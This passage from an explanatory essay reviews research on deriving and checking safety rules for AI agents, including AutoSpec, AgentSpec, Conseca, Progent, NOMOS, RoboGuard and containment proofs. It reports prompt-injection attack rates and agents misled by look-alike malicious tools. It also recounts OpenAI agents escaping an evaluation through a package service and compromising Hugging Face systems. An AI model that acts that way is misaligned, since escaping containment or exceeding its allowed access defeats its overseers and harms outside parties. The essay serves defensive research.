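| Language model as classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The experts' rules for code were too strict, while their rules for robots missed two-thirds of the unsafe runs. AutoSpec corrected both problems. Results were poor without logic programming, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the choice of predicates.

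The scores of 0.98 and 0.93 probably overstate how well the rules would work on new runs. Ma and colleagues say the results in the table come from runs kept back from the learner. But the robot results account for all 52 unsafe robot runs in the data, and both of AutoSpec's scores are identical to its scores on the runs it learned from. The code results are also inconsistent, since they imply 38 unsafe runs for the other four methods and 48 for AutoSpec.

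In a separate, more informative test, Ma and colleagues let AutoSpec learn from a random 70% of the runs and tried the rules on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot rules missed about one in nine unsafe runs, and one in five of their alarms was false. This test included only about 30 robot runs, so the true rates could be quite different.

The unseen runs also resembled the ones AutoSpec had learned from. For code, the unsafe runs came from a single benchmark, and a language model generated the safe ones as harmless counterparts. The similarity between safe and unsafe runs made the task harder, but the prompts also steered the safe runs away from triggering the security predicates, which would have made them easier to separate. The rules would face a harder test if a firm gave its agent a new tool.

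### The three human inputs

People must supply AutoSpec with starting rules, labels and a library of predicates. Of these, the starting rules matter least. In one experiment with code, Ma and colleagues began with a rule that flagged nothing, and AutoSpec still reached an F1 of 0.98 on its training runs after four rounds.

The person who labels the runs decides what ought to happen. If Ana and Ben gave AutoSpec the same runs, but Ana labelled payments to new suppliers as safe and Ben labelled them as unsafe, it would try to fit different rules for each of them. Labelling takes less work than writing rules, partly because the owner can label a whole run without identifying the harmful action. But AutoSpec treats every label as correct, so if Ben labels a fraudulent payment as safe by mistake, it may add an exception that allows the payment.

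The library contains 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent, such as whether code touches a system file or whether a robot is near a danger zone. As in *NOMOS*, programmers write the predicates in advance, so they decide which differences between runs the rules can detect.

Undelivered goods are therefore a problem for AutoSpec too. If the owner labels one payment safe because the goods arrived and an otherwise identical payment unsafe because they did not, AutoSpec cannot tell the two apart without a predicate that tests for delivery. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes AutoSpec cannot fix to help identify missing predicates, but someone still has to write them.

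### Inventing new predicates

Some logic learners can build new predicates from existing ones, which is called predicate invention. In a standard example, a program has to define "grandparent" and is given only "mother" and "father". It can invent a predicate that is true when one person is the mother or father of another, and then apply it twice. This predicate means "parent", although the program might name it p1.

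In this case, the invented predicate is only an abbreviation, since the program could have listed all four kinds of grandparent instead. But the shorter definition is easier to find and is likely to need fewer examples.

Inventing predicates can also make new rules possible. From the predicate "event x directly influenced event y", a learner could build one that is true when x influenced y through a chain of any length. A rule that checks only a fixed number of direct links cannot express this. Developers who use FORGE write such definitions by hand to track untrusted information, so a program that could learn them would save them work.

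However, invented predicates are defined from the original ones, so two runs that agree on all the original predicates at every step also agree on all the invented ones. The program could invent thousands of predicates without any of them showing whether the goods arrived. A learner that used the raw log would have more information, but it would have the same problem if nobody had recorded deliveries. It would also still need labels to determine which distinctions matter.

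### Testing assumptions with a fuzzer

A language model can propose rules by reading a program instead of its logs. Code-Augur (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) is a system that uses this approach to look for security flaws. When it classifies a piece of code as secure, it must write the assumption behind that classification into the program as an assertion, a check that fails if the assumption is false. A fuzzer, which runs the program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, then searches for an input that makes the assertion fail.

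One example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. Two parts of the library must agree on how many channels each pixel has, such as three for red, green and blue. The code checks this but makes an exception for one special format. A language model may see the check and conclude that the code is secure. Code-Augur can record the assumption that the two numbers are equal, and a fuzzer can find a file that breaks it by giving 13 channels in one place and 1 in the other. With that file, the program would later read beyond the end of a four-byte block of memory.

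The assertion makes the mismatch easier for the fuzzer to find. The mismatch causes no visible error when it first occurs, so it gives an ordinary fuzzer no signal to follow. Code-Augur's fuzzer receives a signal when it reaches an assertion, and for some numerical assertions it can also measure how close an input comes to breaking them.

Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code and with Atlantis, which won a US government competition for finding software flaws. Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs, depending on the benchmark, the rival and the language model. Its advantage came mainly from bugs that were not in the benchmarks' lists. When it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, broken assertions led directly to 45 of the 117 bugs it found. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used software, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

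When an assertion fails, either the program or the assumption behind the assertion may be wrong. Code-Augur uses a language model to decide which. To guide the model, Code-Augur uses the code and its documentation to describe what an attacker could control and which parts of the program matter for security. The blog post *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that a human expert should set these boundaries, and warns that a model that misunderstands the code will write its misunderstanding into the assertions. Luo and colleagues checked each of the 22 new vulnerabilities by hand and judged whether the behaviour went against the developers' intentions.

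In gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite navigation receivers, the same assertion failed for both reasons. Code-Augur inferred that a receiver would never report more than 184 visible satellites, because the program had reserved space for only 184. The assertion exposed a real flaw, which was that more than ten parts of the program copied the number from incoming data without checking it, and also showed that the developers' first repair was incomplete. Months later, another input exceeded the limit, but this number was legitimate. One type of receiver can report up to 230 satellites, so the developers raised the limit to 230.

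An assertion that survives fuzzing may still be false, because the fuzzer may have run out of time before finding an input that breaks it. Even a complete search would not show that anyone wants the assertion to hold. If the assistant's software always copies payslips to the former bookkeeper, no input will break the assertion that the former bookkeeper receives a copy, even if the owner wants the copies to stop. A fuzzer could also easily break "at most 20 emails a day" by giving the assistant 21 emails to send, although the owner may not mind the extra one.

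## Rules proposed by language models and approved by people

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model has some information about what an owner would mind, because it learned from the many things people have written about fraud, accidents and privacy. It might suggest that Ben phone new suppliers before paying them, even though he never recorded that wish. This ability is the best reason to doubt that people have to supply a kernel's rules. The norm would still come from outside the kernel, but nobody would have declared it for Ben's firm.

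If the model proposes "block the first payment to a new recipient until someone has phoned them", someone with authority over the firm's money still has to adopt the rule. Ben would adopt it, but Ana would not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this authority to an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer, and does not let outside content extend an agent's permissions. Someone also has to check that the formal version means what Ben wants. If the predicate for "new recipient" tests only the supplier's name, the kernel will not require a phone call when a familiar supplier's bank details change.

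Researchers have tested model-written rules on robots, cars and office assistants, often with impressive results. But these tests provide much more evidence about how well models propose rules than about how well people decide which ones to approve.

### Rules for household robots

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which each rule consists of an event, a set of predicates and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One hand-written rule stops a household robot before it pours a liquid, unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule alone prevented 96 of the 250 hazards in a dataset.

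The developers then asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write the rules. For each kind of agent, o1 received a description of the agent and its tools, along with three rules that the developers had written and the code for their predicates. It also received some guidance about harm:

| Agent | Guidance about harm | Rules o1 wrote | Unseen risky cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 10 safety guidelines and 25 example cases | 10 | 95.56% of 225 |
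| Agent that runs code | Descriptions of the risks and 75 example cases | 25 | 87.26% of 675 |
| Self-driving car | 6 traffic laws | 6 | 5 of 8 |

The developers wrote the ten guidelines by summarising the robot dataset, possibly including the cases they later used for the test. One guideline was not to put objects on a stove burner if they can't be heated. The 95.56% result therefore shows mainly that o1 could turn known hazards into working code. *AgentSpec* suggests that a model could write the guidelines too. That would test more directly whether a model can supply rules that nobody declared.

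The number of false blocks is unclear. *AgentSpec* calls the 95.56% "precision" but defines it as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. It also reports a "recall" of 70.96%, measured using harmless versions of the same tasks. The two figures cannot both be recall on the same risky cases. If the developers swapped the two labels, 70.96% is the precision, and about 29% of the rules' alarms were false.

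Some of o1's rules were too strict. It turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. One of its driving rules made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the developers' rule adjusted the following and overtaking distances. Other rules were too weak. The rule for fog and rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane, and the rule for the stove failed to block a kettle full of wine.

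When the guidance for the code agent mentioned particular configuration files that the agent must not delete, o1 tended to write a predicate that recognised only those files. It could probably have named many similar files if asked, but the kernel runs the predicate, not the model, so o1's knowledge helps only if it is written into the code. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

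### Where models have the most to offer

In the studies Sterling reviews, language models were worse than people at building ontologies like the ones Agentic Redux relies on, though they could do better than novice engineers. On one benchmark, they were better than people at reasoning about an existing ontology. Models could not build an ontology when researchers gave them well-structured nonsense. Sterling concludes that the models' success depends on how thoroughly people have documented the field.

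For the email-and-payments assistant, this suggests that a model should be good at proposing rules about common problems such as invoice fraud, but much worse at proposing rules that depend on the firm's circumstances, such as "stop copying payslips to the bookkeeper, who left in March". Sterling therefore relies on an expert to write the ontology and refine it later.

### Writing a policy for each request

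An agent that handles many kinds of work is hard to govern with one fixed set of rules. For example, deleting emails is fine if the user asked the agent to clear out an inbox, but alarming if the user asked for a summary. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that a security expert would ideally write a separate policy for every request. Since that is impractical, their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write the policies instead.

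Conseca's model receives the request, the documentation for the tools, some example policies and any information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's contacts. It does not receive the contents of emails or files, because an attacker could have written them. The model writes a policy that specifies, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why. Ordinary code then checks every action against this policy.

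In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The model decides that the agent may send emails only from Alice's account, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also forbids deleting emails. Nobody declared these rules. Most are sensible, but the subject-line rule is a poor guess because it would block a reply to an urgent email titled "Server down" unless the agent added "urgent" to the subject.

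Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks that they wrote themselves, repeating each five times:

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No policy | 14.0 |
| Fixed policy that allows everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed policy that blocks all changes | 0.0 |

They also tested whether the policies would stop the agent from forwarding certain emails when the user's request did not justify it. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do whatever urgent emails requested. The fixed permissive policy could not make this distinction. The result is promising for rules that depend on context, but it covers only one kind of inappropriate action, and Conseca was compared only with simple fixed policies, not with policies that experts had written for the same requests.

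Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two fundamental limits. First, the policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the task. Second, the model reads only trusted information, so it cannot predict which actions a task will need when they depend on untrusted information. For example, if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model has to write the policy without reading the email.

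### Updating the policy during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address the second limit by letting the policy change as the agent works. Their system, Progent, denies by default and manages its rules in five steps:

1. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the result could require a change to the policy. It makes this decision without reading the result.
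3. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new policy with the old one.
5. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it permits nothing extra. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion if it allows any call that P does not. Suppose a user asks the agent to follow a to-do list in an email, and one item is to post a summary on Slack. Allowing the agent to post is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting its posts to that name is a narrowing.

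Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink. This holds even if the model misunderstands something or an attacker misleads it. But the solver checks only whether a policy allows more than the previous one, so if the initial policy allows too much, every later policy can too without needing approval. Narrowing a policy by mistake could also do harm, for example by blocking the payment of wages.

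On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. Only 6% of its policy updates were expansions. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test to represent a careless user, so human approval contributed nothing to the result. The initial policies, without updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. On these tasks, the model was good at working out what each request required.

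It did less well on another benchmark, where 3.9% of attacks still succeeded. Most of the failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand using that knowledge, no attacks succeeded. The model did not have this information because neither the request nor the list of tools showed which tools were trustworthy.

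### Requests that do not name a recipient

*NOMOS* reports a similar problem with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It compares Progent with its own system, which compiles its rules once from a policy document. Both used the same small open model as the agent, and Progent also used that model to write its policies.

| Source of the rules | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
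|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Each user request (Progent) | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| The policy document (*NOMOS*) | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The 5.6% is 16 successes in 288 attempts, and all 16 came from four user requests. Two were requests to pay a bill, one of them "like last month", and the other two concerned refunds. None of the four named the account that should receive the money. A model can infer from "pay the bill" that the agent needs to make a payment, but it cannot write a rule about a recipient the request does not identify.

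The people who wrote the policy document had decided in advance to allow payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before, however vaguely the user phrased the request. This rule wrongly blocked the payment of one legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

This comparison favours *NOMOS* in some respects. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and they could test only the automatic version of Progent because Progent's public code includes no hand-written policies. With only 16 tasks, the difference in how many each system completed when not under attack could be due to chance. A larger model might also have written better policies for Progent. But it would still have needed a trustworthy source for the recipient, such as the record of past payments, and someone would have had to decide that the agent could rely on that source.

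### Applying a designer's rules to a new place

A designer can also write general rules and have a model work out what they mean in a particular situation. RoboGuard, a system presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), works this way. The designer describes the robot and supplies rules such as "do not harm humans". As the robot moves, it updates a map of the places and objects nearby. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule in turn, and writes formulas about what the robot may do.

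Suppose one of the rules is to keep emergency exits clear, and the map shows an exit next to region 3. The model might write a formula that means "never stop in region 3". A program then checks the robot's plan step by step against all the formulas. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program replaces the plan with one that satisfies them.

The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to manipulate it. In tests with such users, in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

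Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas. They add that the robot's safety therefore depends on whether the formulas match what the designer considers safe. The designer has approved the general rules, but the model keeps writing new formulas as the map changes. If the model fails to connect a blocked doorway with the rule about emergency exits, the program will accept a plan that breaks that rule.

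This division of labour suits common-sense rules about physical harm, on which most people agree. It would work less well for a rule such as "do not take unreasonable risks with the firm's money", because Ana and Ben could both give the assistant that rule and still want opposite decisions about the plumber.

### Preventing rules that merely describe the code

A model that reads existing code before writing rules for it may turn what the code already does into a requirement. For example, if the code sends a copy of every payslip to the former bookkeeper, the model might write a rule requiring that. A proof that the code follows the rule would then succeed without showing that the code does what the owner wants.

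Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, designed a system to prevent this. They wanted to prove that PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, enforces its limits whatever the AI model does. The agent may read files in only one folder, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. The proof assumes that the model may return any action the framework's interface can express, and shows that every step of the framework corresponds to a step the specification permits.

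Experts have usually had to write such specifications and proofs by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues called this work a bottleneck in their 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI". Moon and Varshney automated much of it with Claude models. The model that writes the safety properties receives a description of the framework's interface and a template of the properties that matter, but it cannot read the framework's code. Later, a model reads the code and describes it formally, but it cannot weaken the properties.

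The resulting property depends only on the interface description, the template and the language model's weights, so the code cannot influence the property once those are fixed. The model may still have some knowledge of the code, because PocketFlow dates from 2024 and could have been in the training data.

The system also applies three tests before it attempts the final proof:

- The specification must be well formed.
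- The proof must fail when the system removes almost all of the supporting invariant. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- The proof must fail when a language model inserts a plausible error.

Moon and Varshney tried the system on two small agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. The first agent reads files, a task the template was designed to cover. The properties were almost the same in both runs, and neither set merely described the code, so this comparison doesn't show that hiding the code was necessary.

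The second agent searches documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for its main actions. When the model could not read the code, it used an existing field as a stand-in, so the safety property had something to test. When it could read the code, it left the field empty because the template did not fit. The property then held trivially, because every action in an empty record is permitted. This was the same kind of fault as the empty string in ClampAI's introductory example.

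The empty property passed all three tests and the final proof. Moon and Varshney propose another check that each safety property can apply to at least one real action. They also acknowledge that the policy may not capture what people intended. In their system, the intention comes from the template and whoever chooses the folder, the tools and the maximum number of steps.

### What approvers have to notice

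In most of these systems, a person can review the model's proposals, but the published tests show little about how well people do this. Progent's best result, in which no attacks succeeded, came from a setting with manual approval. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone and would always refuse to add a malicious address. The result therefore shows what ideal approval could achieve, but doesn't measure how often an ordinary owner would decide correctly.

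People will probably make mistakes when they approve rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as a basic concern in security design, because users may approve requests they don't understand and administrators may write rules that are too permissive. It identifies human weaknesses as a factor in two of the eleven attacks it analyses. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that phone users often grant apps more permissions than they should, and that people get tired of confirming actions when they have to confirm too many. They expect policies written for each request to reduce this fatigue, but have not tested that.

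Even at Progent's rate of 6%, an assistant that made 50 policy updates a day would send its owner about three approval requests a day, or more than 1,000 a year. Nearly all of them would probably be harmless, and the owner might eventually stop reading them.

*AgentSpec* offers some evidence about human review, although the reviewers were its own developers. Their hand-written rules flagged 333 programs that a code agent tried to run, and the developers judged 58 of these (17%) harmless. All 58 came from four of the 25 categories of risk, and in those four categories the developers allowed every flagged program. So careful review by experts can correct rules that are too strict. But judging individual programs is easier than approving a rule, which requires a person to consider every call the rule might apply to.

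An explanation in ordinary language can help if it matches the rule. In Conseca's policy for Alice, the explanation states that the recipient of an email must be on the list of work contacts. The rule itself allows any address at work.com, even one that is not on the list. If Alice read only the explanation, she would approve a more permissive rule than she intended. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or possibly software, to check that the explanations match the rules.

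A reviewer can also understand a rule and still be wrong about what it will achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections to the internet, but the agents could also use a shared service for downloading software packages, and this service could make outside requests on their behalf. The restriction was easy to understand, but a reviewer would have needed to know how the package service worked to see that it was insufficient.

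Software can make the reviewer's job easier by showing them an example, as it can when comparing two translations of a written policy. When a solver finds that a new policy is an expansion, it can usually produce a call that only the new policy allows, such as Ben's payment to the plumber. But if a policy adds several permissions at once, a single example might show only a harmless one, so the kernel would have to present each permission separately.

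Such questions cannot reveal a rule that the model never proposed. To find missing rules, the reviewer has to start from the firm's work instead of the list of proposals, as in Sterling's check of a typical case. Any missing rule then goes into the ontology, and the model derives the invariants again.

How often people have to review rules depends on where the rules come from. A bank could have an expert spend a day on a fixed rule about recipients, because the rule would cover thousands of requests. But a policy that a model writes for a single request lasts only for that task, and reviewing it properly could take longer than the task itself. Both Conseca and Progent make review of the initial policy optional.
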